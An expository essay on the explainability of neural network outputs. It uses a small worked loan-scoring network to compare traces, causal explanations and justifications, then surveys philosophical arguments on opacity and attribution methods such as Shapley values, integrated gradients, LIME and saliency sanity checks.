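# Whether neural network outputs can be explained, and whether likeness to the brain makes them rational

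## What a neural network computes and what counts as explaining it

A neural network is a program that computes its output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections between those units. The name comes from the brain's nerve cells, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled mathematically in 1943, though the programs have since become very different from biological networks. Neural networks now recognise faces, read handwriting, play games and write text, and some of their outputs influence who gets a loan or what treatment a patient receives.

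People who receive a neural network's output tend to ask why the network produced it, and the people who built the program often cannot tell them. This is partly because a request to "explain" an output can mean several different things. A network small enough to work out on paper helps to separate these meanings.

### A network with eight numbers

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income, x1, and savings, x2, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The network is:

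f = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 2·ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5)

ReLU (short for rectified linear unit) is a function that leaves a positive number as it is and turns anything else into 0. The formula contains two units, one for each ReLU. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, then adds the results and a fixed number and applies ReLU to the sum. Unit A gives income and savings a weight of 1 each and subtracts 1, so it stays at 0 until income and savings together exceed 1. Unit B gives income a weight of 1 and savings a weight of −1 and subtracts 0.5, so it rises above 0 only when income exceeds savings by more than 0.5. The output doubles both results and adds them. Income and savings make up the first layer, A and B the second, and the output the last.

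| Income, savings | Unit A | Unit B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(−0.5) = 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(0.5) = 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(−1.5) = 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | ReLU(−0.5) = 0 | 0 |

The eight numbers in this network are invented, but in a real network training finds them. The weights start out more or less arbitrary. A training program runs the network on past cases for which the right answer is known, measures the error in each output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, a method called gradient descent. Suppose the records give the applicant at (1, 1) a correct score of 1.5. The network's score is 2, so the squared error is 0.25. Unit A contributed 1, multiplied by an output weight of 2. By calculus, the slope of the error with respect to that weight is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, and a step of a tenth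 of the slope takes the weight from 2 to 1.9. This change alone lowers the score to 1.9 and the squared error to 0.16. Unit B contributed nothing, so its output weight doesn't change. The training program does the same for the other weights and the other applicants, many times over.

Programmers choose the arrangement of layers, the measure of error and the rule for changing weights, but not the weights themselves. If a particular weight is 1.9, nobody had a reason for giving it that value.

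### What changes with billions of weights

The arithmetic stays the same, and a computer can still print an exact record of every multiplication and addition that led to an output, but the record is very long. A network that uses each of a billion weights once performs a billion multiplications. A person checking one per second, without sleep, would need nearly 32 years to check them all. A language model, which is a network that writes text, repeats its calculation for every word or part of a word.

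A large network is hard to explain partly because of its length, but also because nobody has a shorter description of the whole. The little loan network does have such a description: one unit responds to income and savings together, and the other to income well in excess of savings. Anyone who knows this can predict roughly what the next applicant will get. *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, by the pseudonymous blogger Gyges, gives the example of a poem that a language model writes on request. Each word depends on every word of the request, the poem so far, a small random factor and the contents of the whole network. A computer can trace all of this, but a summary of the trace is usually either uninformative or still too much to take in. Reading the training code does not help either, because the code is the same whichever poem comes out.

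Gyges goes further and predicts that some advanced systems will have no explanation smaller than the system itself. This conjecture rests on an idealised case in which a network has no waste. The same essay describes parts of language models that researchers have worked out, so at least some outputs have shorter explanations.

### Trace, causal explanation and justification

The lender from the earlier example now lends to anyone with a score of 0.5 or more. An applicant with full savings and no income scores 0, so the lender refuses her, and she asks why.

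An engineer could give her the trace, a complete record of the operations: 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and 0 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the score is 0. But she probably wanted to know whether her income or her savings led to the rejection. She can't learn that from the record of one calculation, because the answer depends on the scores that other inputs would have produced. With full income and the same savings, the score would have been 2. With no savings and the same income, it would still have been 0, so her income was the cause. This is a causal explanation, an account of what in the input or the network produced the output. Someone who understands the formula can get it from the weights, but she could also get it without seeing the formula, by sending in two more forms and comparing the replies.

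A correct causal explanation may still not satisfy anyone. Suppose two more applicants both have an income of 0.8. One has no savings, scores 0.6 and gets the loan. The other has savings of 0.2, scores 0.2 and does not. The second applicant's savings lowered the score through the −1 in unit B. This explanation is correct, but it is a bad reason for turning someone down. A justification is an account of why an output is right or acceptable, whatever produced it. More detail about the weights could not provide one here. The lender would need evidence from outside the network, such as repayment records showing that modest savers on this income default more often than people with no savings. It seems unlikely that records would show this.

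An output can also be justified without being explained. A loan officer who has never seen the network can justify lending to the applicant at (1, 1), who has a high income and large savings, provided that people like that generally repay. The justification would be just as good if a coin toss had approved the loan, because it contains no information about how the approval came about.

People don't usually separate these requests in ordinary talk. A customer who asks "why?" after being refused usually wants both the cause, so that she can change it, and a justification, so that she can accept or contest the decision. An engineer who asks the same question may want the trace, to look for a fault in the arithmetic. It is easy to give one person what the other needed, and even easier for someone who receives a fluent causal explanation to mistake it for a justification.

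### Process rationality and outcome rationality

The word "rational" has a similar ambiguity. In his 1976 essay *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, observed that the two fields used the word for different things. Economists called behaviour rational when it was "appropriate to the achievement of given goals" under the conditions at hand, which Simon called substantive rationality. Psychologists meant behaviour that is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation", which he called procedural rationality. We can use the plainer names outcome rationality and process rationality, and extend the definitions slightly to cover predictions as well as actions. Outcome rationality is reaching decisions that serve the goal or fit the evidence, by whatever process. Process rationality is reaching a decision by steps that are good reasons for it.

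Simon illustrated the economists' sense of rationality with the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional limits. Given the prices and the limits, there is one right answer, however anyone arrives at it. A psychologist would care about how a person finds it.

Either kind of rationality can occur without the other. In one experiment Simon describes, people watch a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols are X and 30% are O, and are rewarded for each correct guess about the next one. Guessing X every time gives 70% accuracy, but almost nobody does this. The only exceptions Simon knew of were expert game theorists at the Rand Corporation. Other people look for a pattern, extrapolate it, and guess X about as often as it appears, which lowers their accuracy to 58%. A program that only printed X would have scored higher than these subjects, even though they were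 thinking about the problem and it was not.

Simon (2000), in *Bounded Rationality in Social Science*, cites experiments by Gode and Sunder with "zero intelligence" trading programs, which accept any trade on the right side of a fixed price limit. Their markets usually settled at the competitive price, though perhaps a little more slowly than markets with more sophisticated traders. An observer who saw only the final prices might well have thought the traders were somewhat shrewd.

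Economists had a practical motive for caring only about outcomes. If a firm always does what maximises its profit, they can predict its behaviour from its goal and circumstances without looking inside it. Simon compared this to predicting the shape of jelly by looking at the mould. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is similar, and involves predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The method works as long as the system does in fact behave in the way that best serves its goals.

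For the loan network, a good record of predicting who repays would be evidence of outcome rationality, but the lender would learn little from it about the process. The applicant at (1, 1) scores high because income and savings are both high, which are decent reasons for lending. The applicant at (0.8, 0.2) scores low because of savings, which is not a decent reason for refusing. The overall record could still look excellent if few applicants resemble the second one. The lender can judge these reasons without settling whether arithmetic inside a network can count as "deliberation".

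### Limits on human reasoning

No one always reasons well, so networks should not be judged against a person who does. Simon called this human limitation bounded rationality. The classical theory of choice assumed someone who knows every alternative, can work out what follows from each and can rank all the results. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) proposed replacing this with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), listed the main shortfalls: people do not know all the alternatives, are uncertain about outside events, and cannot calculate the consequences. So they search and stop at the first option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. Someone selling a house, for example, sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer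 that reaches it. In chess, Simon estimated that sixteen moves, eight a side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations from a middle-game position. Searching only for clearly winning lines cut the number to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two positions he tried. Simon noted that the economist Gary Becker called any departure from maximising "irrational". That seems too harsh, because a person who satisfices can have good reasons for a choice without having the best ones. People who read explanations have the same limits, so a complete trace of a large network is of little use to them.

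The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied where human judgment goes wrong within those bounds. In *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2003), Kahneman distinguishes intuition (System 1), which is fast, automatic and effortless, from reasoning (System 2), which is slow, deliberate and effortful. In one of his examples, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Nearly everyone asked for the price of the ball first thinks of 10 cents. The answer is 5 cents, and 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got it wrong, although a few seconds of checking would have shown them the mistake. Kahneman also recognizes that long practice can make intuition accurate. A chess master can walk past a board and announce mate in three, and an experienced nurse can pick up subtle signs of approaching heart failure. Such judgments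 may have a good deal of outcome rationality even where the expert would struggle to list the steps, and one might think of a neural network's output in the same way.

Kahneman also retells an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues on how people respond to explanations. A stranger tried to cut into the queue for a copying machine. By Kahneman's account, a request without a reason failed, but almost anything in the form of an explanation succeeded, including "because I want to make copies". If people accept an empty reason that easily from another person, they may also accept one from a machine, particularly if its name and design remind them of a brain.

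Can anyone explain the outputs of large neural networks, and if so, do they provide a trace, a causal explanation or a justification? Does a network's likeness to the brain give any reason to trust its outputs when no such explanation is available?

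## Why the programmers cannot account for an output

Programmers can read every line of a neural network's code and still be unable to explain one of its outputs. Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks this is because an account of a network's operations does not explain its decisions. He made this argument in *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* (2022) and added a definition of explanation in a set of lecture slides, *Deep Neural Networks, Explanations, and Rationality* (2023). Some steps of the argument are much stronger than others.

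### From the code to the weights

The same program would make different decisions if its training had gone slightly differently, so Lee infers that the explanation for a decision must be in the numbers that training produced. Suppose, for example, that training had left the weight on savings in unit B of the loan network at 0 instead of −1. The program would still multiply, add and apply ReLU, but the applicant with an income of 0.8 and savings of 0.2 would score 0.6 instead of 0.2, and would get the loan.

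Lee's own example is AlphaGo, the program that beat a top-ranked Go player in 2016. By his account its code contains no reasoning about Go, only instructions for building a very large set of numbers and refining it over millions of practice games. (This is a little unfair to the programmers, who also wrote a search through possible moves.)

The inference works when we compare two networks. If two lenders run the same code and only one refuses an applicant, the difference must lie in the weights. But an applicant usually wants to know why the lender refused her and accepted her neighbour. The weights were the same for both, so the difference lies in what the two applicants put on the form.

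The weights also have causes, which are sometimes easy to state. The philosopher Rémy Demichelis gives an example in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024). When asked for a dumbbell, an image system kept adding a human arm because every training photo of a dumbbell showed someone holding it. This explanation is short and useful, and people can understand it without reading the weights.

Lee next claims that the weights do not map simply onto symbols for the inputs and the possible decisions. Knowing how training adjusts the weights does little to explain why it produced this particular set of numbers. Demichelis makes the same complaint about the values that pass between units, arguing that if neuron 456 holds the number 0.42, nobody can say what that number means.

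Although single weights have no meaning on their own, a group of them can mean something, as the weights of each unit in the loan network do. Experiments can test whether larger networks also contain groups of weights that we can read in this way, and researchers have found some.

### Does an explanation have to be a short chain of deductions?

Lee defines an explanation as a chain of logical deductions from the input to the conclusion. The chain has to be short, because people can follow only a few steps (a point he takes from Simon), and people have to accept its rules. A network's output comes from billions or trillions of arithmetic operations, and there may be no short chain of accepted deductions that describes what they did. So explaining the operations does not explain the decision. Lee compares explaining a decision this way to describing the outbreak of a war by the interactions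 of protons and electrons.

The comparison seems to support a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Particle physics is the wrong level of description for a war, but historians still explain wars at another level, using things like alliances and mobilisation plans. Complexity scientists build this into their idea of emergence. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a system's emergent properties are those we can describe by replacing a mass of detailed mechanism with a few "effective variables and theories". If a network's abilities are emergent in this sense, then by definition they have a shorter description, though somebody would still have to find it.

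An explanation can be useful even without a short chain of deductions. By sending in two more forms, the refused applicant learns what she would have to change, although what she learns is not a deduction under accepted rules and includes nothing about the network's operations.

Lee's definition fits a justification better than a causal explanation. A loan officer would defend a refusal by offering a series of acceptable steps from the applicant's circumstances to "refuse the loan." In the slides, Lee also makes the more modest and correct claim that knowing the operations does not help a person judge whether the decision is justified.

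The argument does count against saying that a network reached its output by good reasoning. If no short chain of reasons describes the computation, nobody is entitled to say that such a chain produced the output. Someone who offers one anyway may be rationalising, which means giving a plausible reason that did not cause the decision. Lee expects engineers to build machines that produce such rationalisations once laws demand explanations, and he likens a network's decisions to human intuition, which people also explain after the fact.

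His further claim that neural networks are "not fundamentally algorithmic" is harder to accept. He uses "computation" narrowly, to mean a series of discrete steps on discrete data that has all its inputs at the start and stops with an answer. He says training does not fit this definition because it relies on feedback. Some experimental networks also replace their middle layers with a physical system, in one case a bucket of water. But a lender who asks about one output is usually asking about a network whose weights no longer change, running on an ordinary computer. Such a network meets all his conditions, because it takes the form, performs a fixed series of operations on digital numbers and stops.

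### A description shorter than the weights

Lindsay (2022), a computational neuroscientist, is more hopeful. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* proposes trying out the methods of brain research on artificial networks, where every unit can be inspected. She thinks it reasonable to assume that a trained network has some description more compressed than a list of all its weights and activity values, and that the same is true of the brain. One objection is that trained networks are too distributed and unconstrained to have any simpler description, and she grants that nothing guarantees a satisfying one.

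Neuroscientists already use descriptions of this kind. A chain of areas in the visual system lets us recognise an object from different angles, and one account is that each area "untangles" the responses to different objects a little more, until they are easy to tell apart. This account leaves out nearly everything about individual cells and has no equations, but researchers can derive experiments from it. Lindsay would judge a description of an artificial network the same way, by whether predictions based on it come true. She insists on this test because complicated systems are "easy to find stories in", and a false story can be as satisfying as a true one.

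Her claim as worded is almost certainly right, and we can prove a version of it. If we swap units A and B in the loan network, together with their connections, every score stays the same, so the order of the units carries no information about the output. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orders, and we can leave out the roughly 8,500 binary digits it takes to specify one of them.

This doesn't help a reader. If each unit has 1,000 incoming weights of 16 digits each, the full list for the layer runs to 16 million digits, and the saving is about 0.05%. A description with that saving and a one-sentence summary are both "more compressed than the weights". We want to know how much shorter the description can get before it starts giving wrong answers, and Lindsay has no general argument about that.

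Some neuroscientists would give up the search. Lindsay cites Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, who doubt that many current approaches to the brain can give researchers what they want. Others propose describing a system's architecture, objective and learning rule instead. This may be good advice for people who study brains, where all three are unknown. The programmers of an artificial network already know all three, because they chose them, but they still can't say why the lender refused a particular applicant.

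### Full accuracy and comprehension

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a more ambitious claim. His *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining "certain decisions" in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He is mainly concerned with a future superintelligent system acting in new and unrestricted domains, and he accepts that simple systems, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe, can be explained.

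In his example, a network considers 100 facts about a loan applicant. An explanation that lists all 100 with their weights is accurate but useless to her. An explanation that gives only the top one or two is easy to follow, but he calls it inaccurate, because the others also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

It seems to me that "inaccurate" is the wrong word here, or at least that it covers two different faults.

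An explanation can be true without being complete. In the small loan network, an applicant with no income scores 0 whatever her savings. Anyone can understand that statement, and it mentions none of the eight numbers. Similarly, in the larger network, this applicant's missed payments might have been enough for a refusal whatever the other 99 entries contained. The dilemma arises only when no small group of facts determines the result, so that any shortlist would mislead her.

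Yampolskiy also offers a proof that treats explaining as a kind of lossless compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one. For example, there are 8 strings of three digits and 7 shorter ones. No method can therefore shorten every string without losing information, because at least two strings would have to share a shorter version. Any lossless method can shorten fewer than 1 string in 500 by ten digits or more. Yampolskiy argues that if we write a network and its input as one long string, some of these strings will have no shorter equivalent and so no explanation.

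The mathematics is sound, but it applies to all possible strings, and trained networks are an unusual subset of them. Training pushes weights towards patterns in the data, so there is no reason to expect the weights to look random. An explanation of one output also doesn't need to contain enough information to rebuild the whole network. Yampolskiy would need to prove that the information relevant to real decisions is nearly incompressible, and he doesn't attempt this.

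Part of his claim follows from the definitions. If an accurate explanation must include every contributing factor, and a comprehensible one can include only a few, then no explanation of an output with many factors can be both. We can avoid this limit by accepting less than 100% accuracy. The limit would matter in practice only if every explanation short enough to read misled people about the cases they care about, which would take evidence from actual networks to establish.

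His conclusion that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable also goes further than his definition, which covers only "certain decisions". One of his examples counts against this conclusion, because a chess program could explain sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves.

### Kinds of opacity

A system is opaque when a person who can see its workings still cannot tell why it gave an output. Many writers use the word more broadly, to include cases where people can't see the workings at all. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical knowledge in the reader, and opacity that comes from the characteristics and scale of machine learning.

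Suppose the lender keeps the eight numbers of its network secret. The applicant cannot tell why she was refused, but the lender can, and it could solve the problem by publishing the numbers. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this "shallow opacity" and regards it as a matter of power. Better tools for analysing networks would help little, because the lender could keep their results secret too.

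If the lender publishes the numbers, an applicant who has never heard of a ReLU still won't understand them. She needs some teaching or an engineer to explain the formula, though a program that put it into plain language might work as well. If the network has a billion weights, the engineer can't understand it either. Müller calls this standard or "black box" opacity, and better tools can help most with it.

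Much of this last kind of opacity seems to come from a system's size rather than from its being a neural network, so a tool that found short and reliable descriptions would remove much of it. Yampolskiy points out that we could in principle convert any network into explicit rules, in the form of an enormous tree of "if" statements. People could read each line and would still not understand the whole. The loan network, on the other hand, is easy to understand even though it is a neural network.

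The philosopher Paul Humphreys allowed for this kind of progress in a 2009 definition, which Müller quotes. For Humphreys, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements of the process that matter. A network that is opaque to every engineer today may not be opaque to them in ten years. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek later changed the definition to concern the steps of a justification rather than the elements of the process.

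Müller's third category, "deep opacity", concerns what a set of data might reveal. An organisation may release records that it believes to be anonymous, and years later someone combines them with another dataset and identifies the people in them. No expert could have ruled this out beforehand, because no expert knows all future methods. Better tools make the problem worse, since each new method can extract more from the same records, though adding carefully measured noise to the data can limit the damage. Deep opacity does not imply that a network's refusal of a loan must remain unexplained, so it is not the proof of permanent inexplicability that Yampolskiy was after.

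### Whether explanation has limits in principle

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, thinks there are permanent limits to how well neural networks can be explained. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, he describes them as emergent orders, systems such as markets that result from human action but not human design. Training keeps whatever works, whether or not anyone can understand it.

Ball supports this with Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A system is irreducible if the only way to learn what it will do is to carry out all the steps. Wolfram expects that we can trace an irreducible network's steps and see that it works, without ever having a high-level account of why. Ball infers that there may be a trade-off between how powerful a network is and how well people can interpret it. He still expects engineers to make networks fairly, perhaps very, predictable.

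Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, similarly says that the large-scale behaviour of language models cannot be analytically derived. By contrast, *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (2024), a note published by Max Planck Law, classes the predictive capacity of networks as only "weakly emergent", which is compatible with explaining the whole by its parts. These positions may be closer than they look, because a computer produces the behaviour from the weights every time it runs the network, even if no formula can derive it.

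Irreducibility mainly makes a network's outputs hard to predict, and a person who asks about an output already has it. Even if the only way to find a network's answer is to run it, an engineer can still run it on two forms and compare the results. Irreducibility would rule out a compact theory of everything the network does. Ball gives reasons to suspect that large networks have no such theory, but he does not show it.

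Demichelis, whose article appeared in his own English translation in March 2026, objects instead that the question is badly put. He starts from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist who hears a stranger say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears or its posture, and pointing does not settle which. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that people learn words through use, and that no rule fixes how to apply a word, because we would need another rule for applying the first. Developers could not write down rules for recognising a cat, so they turned to neural networks and gave them examples instead. Demichelis therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask which rule a network follows when it calls something a cat, because there never was one.

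This argument is a good reason not to expect a neat definition of "cat" in a network's weights, but it is less convincing as a general claim. Wittgenstein's regress concerns people who have to interpret a rule before they can follow it, whereas a computer carries out the arithmetic without interpreting anything. The network therefore does follow a rule from pixels to labels, though we may not be able to state it in terms of features such as ears and whiskers. Demichelis also sets a high standard by reserving "explainability" for accounts with no ambiguity. He calls anything less "interpretability", and he thinks we are morally obliged to attempt it where systems may discriminate against people. An applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would have got her the loan needs only interpretability.

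## Explaining an output by its inputs

A loan applicant can submit a second form with a higher income to see whether it would have got her the loan, but it is harder to say how much of her score came from income and how much from savings. Feature attribution methods try to measure this by dividing an output among the inputs and giving each a number for its contribution. They are post hoc, meaning that someone applies them to a trained network after it has produced the output. Several methods are in common use, and they can give different numbers for the same output of the same network.

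The loan network is small enough to show why. Its scores were 2 at (1, 1), 1 at (1, 0), and 0 at both (0, 1) and (0, 0). To divide up the score of the applicant at (1, 1), we need a baseline, which is an input to compare hers with. The obvious choice is (0, 0), which represents an applicant with no income and no savings.

### Three ways to divide a score

The simplest method removes one input at a time. It sets that input to its baseline value and records how far the score falls. If x is the applicant's form and b is the baseline, the contribution of input i is:

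f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

Removing income gives 2 − 0 = 2, and removing savings gives 2 − 1 = 1. These add up to 3, although the score is only 2. Unit A adds 2 points and needs both income and savings, so removing either one wipes out the same 2 points and the method counts them twice. (Removing savings costs only 1 point overall because unit B then adds 1 back.)

Removing one input at a time can also understate an input's importance. If a lender approved anyone with a high income or large savings, removing either one from an applicant who had both would not change the decision, so each would get a score of 0. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, encountered this problem with decision trees, where changing a single input often did not change the prediction.

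Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the double counting. We start from the baseline, switch the inputs to their actual values one after another, and record how much the score changes at each step. Because the result depends on the order, we average over all possible orders. In symbols, with n inputs:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of the other inputs, f(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have their actual values, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The loan network's two inputs can come in two orders. If income comes first, it adds 1 and savings then adds 1. If savings comes first, it adds 0 and income then adds 2. The averages are 1.5 for income and 0.5 for savings, which add up to 2.

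Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP on this idea. SHAP usually replaces the single baseline with an average over other people's records. The number of sets doubles with every extra input, so for models with many inputs SHAP has to estimate the values from a sample of the sets.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which move all the inputs from the baseline to their actual values together, in a straight line:

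IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + t(x − b) dt

The integral is the average slope of the score with respect to input i along the line. Income and savings are equal all along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so unit B never rises above 0. Unit A stays at 0 for the first half of the line, and in the second half the slope is 2 for each input. The average slope for each input is therefore 1, and income and savings get 1 each, which also adds up to 2.

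| Method | Question it answers | Income, savings against (0, 0) | Income, savings against (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | How far would the score fall without this input? | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Shapley values | How much does this input add, averaged over all orders? | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | How much does this input add if all rise in proportion? | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

All of these numbers are correct. A lender who wants to know what would happen if this applicant lost her savings can use removal, which shows that her score would fall by 1. Integrated gradients give income and savings equal credit because the two contribute equally when they grow at the same rate. The straight path they follow never comes near (1, 0), where income earns a point without any savings. One of the two Shapley orders passes through (1, 0), so income gets a larger share.

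If we change the baseline to (1, 0), we are asking why she scored higher than someone with the same income and no savings. The two differ only in savings, so every method attributes the whole score difference of 1 to savings. Income's Shapley value drops from 1.5 to 0, although the network and the applicant are unchanged.

Uniqueness theorems turn the choice between attribution methods into a choice between lists of properties. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once we have decided how to represent a missing input, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions must add up to the output, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall when a change in the model makes it contribute at least as much as before in every combination. Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed uniqueness for integrated gradients, based on a different list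 of properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply four new lists that do single the method out. For the function min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give everything to x1 and Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either "somewhat subjective".

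### Fitting a simple model nearby

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the network near one input. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on each, and fits a simple formula g to the results by minimising:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies z, which are versions of a text with some words deleted or of a photograph with some patches greyed out. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and the penalty Ω(g) keeps the formula short, for example by allowing no more than ten words.

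Suppose we apply LIME to the applicant at (1, 1), using the four combinations of present and absent inputs. If all four count equally, the best-fitting formula gives income 1.5 and savings 0.5, the same as the Shapley values. As the weight on the most distant copy, (0, 0), shrinks to zero, the numbers approach the removal values, 2 and 1. If we instead change income and savings only slightly, LIME finds the slope at (1, 1), which is 2 for each. The user has to choose how to make the copies and what counts as near, and the answer depends on both choices. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights, which are based on rules of thumb, do not generally produce Shapley values, but that another set of weights does.

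Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that people could already read, namely decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten words to judge a product review. On average, LIME found over 90% of the words these models used. Because the researchers knew the right answer, this is good evidence of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what produced the output. However, models for which the right answer is known least need explaining.

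Their most famous experiment used a deliberately bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Google's Inception network converted the photographs into numbers, and a logistic regression was trained on those numbers to classify each animal as a wolf or a husky. In 60 further photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

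The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted it to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which marked the patches that had contributed to each prediction, only 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

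The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change, though probably not most of it. LIME supplied only the causal explanation, and the students already knew that snow is a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf. A user who doesn't know which reasons are good, as may happen with an unfamiliar disease or a new kind of fraud, would get less from the same explanation.

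*LIMEtree* (2020) questions whether LIME can hide snow. LIME hides a patch by filling it with its average colour, and a patch of snow filled this way still looks like snow, so the altered copies may not have tested the effect of removing it. This is a fair criticism of the method, but it weakens the experiment less. *LIMEtree* appears to use a general classifier that can also answer "chihuahua", whereas Ribeiro and colleagues knew from the training photographs and 60 further ones that theirs relied on snow. Ribeiro and colleagues also admit that hiding patches cannot explain some behaviour, such as a model labelling sepia photographs "retro".

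### The smallest change that would alter the output

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have altered the decision, rather than dividing up the score. Formally, it is the form x′ closest to x among those scoring on the other side of the lender's cut-off of 0.5.

For the applicant with full savings and no income, the counterfactual explanation is that an income of 0.25 would have got her the loan, since f(0.25, 1) = 0.5. The successful applicant at (1, 1) would have been refused if her income had been below 0.25, but no loss of savings would have changed the decision, because with full income the score never falls below 1. Integrated gradients gave her income and savings equal credit, so she can't learn from those attributions which of the two she could lose and still get the loan.

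The applicant with an income of 0.8 and savings of 0.2 is more awkward. She could have got the loan in any of these ways:

- raising her income to 0.875
- cutting her savings to 0.05
- raising her savings to 0.45

All of them are true, but two imply opposite advice about savings. The income change is the smallest if equal steps in income and savings count the same. If the lender decides that income is three times as hard to change, the smallest change to a single entry is for her to get rid of most of her savings. So someone has to choose a measure of distance, much as someone has to choose a baseline for an attribution. A lender that didn't want to admit to penalising savings could choose a measure that keeps the second item off the form.

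Still, a lender or applicant can check each statement by sending in the changed form, which nobody can do with an attribution of 1.5.

### Testing saliency maps by destroying the network

An image classifier has an input for every pixel, so researchers usually display its attributions as a picture, called a saliency map, in which the important pixels are bright. These maps often look convincing. If a network labels an image "bird" and the map shows the outline of a bird, people tend to think the network based its answer on the bird.

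Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the new maps with the original. A network with random weights cannot recognise birds, so its map should look very different. In another test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. This network did no better than chance on new images, so its maps should also differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

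Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests. Plain gradients use the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, while GradCAM uses slopes at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed when the network had random weights, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training.

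With integrated gradients, the bird was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, so a person could easily have taken the map for a good explanation from a working network. But randomisation scrambled the signs of the map's values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, almost at once. The correlation between the old and new rankings fell to about zero with signs included but stayed well above zero without them.

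*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) repaired the methods by modifying the maps so that they no longer show the bird when the weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) instead questioned the original tests. It used images containing several objects and trained networks to attend to one of them. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, which suggests that the original images contributed to the failure, perhaps because a good explanation of a photograph of a single bird may look much like a drawing of its edges.

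A map that fails the check on a given task can't explain what the weights did there, because it ignores them. Passing proves much less, since a program that used the weights to generate random dots would also pass. Researchers still use the check for this limited purpose. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used it to confirm that the maps from a new image classifier changed when its weights did.

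### What practitioners do when methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. It bothered them when the methods differed on which inputs were most important, ranked them in a different order or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales.

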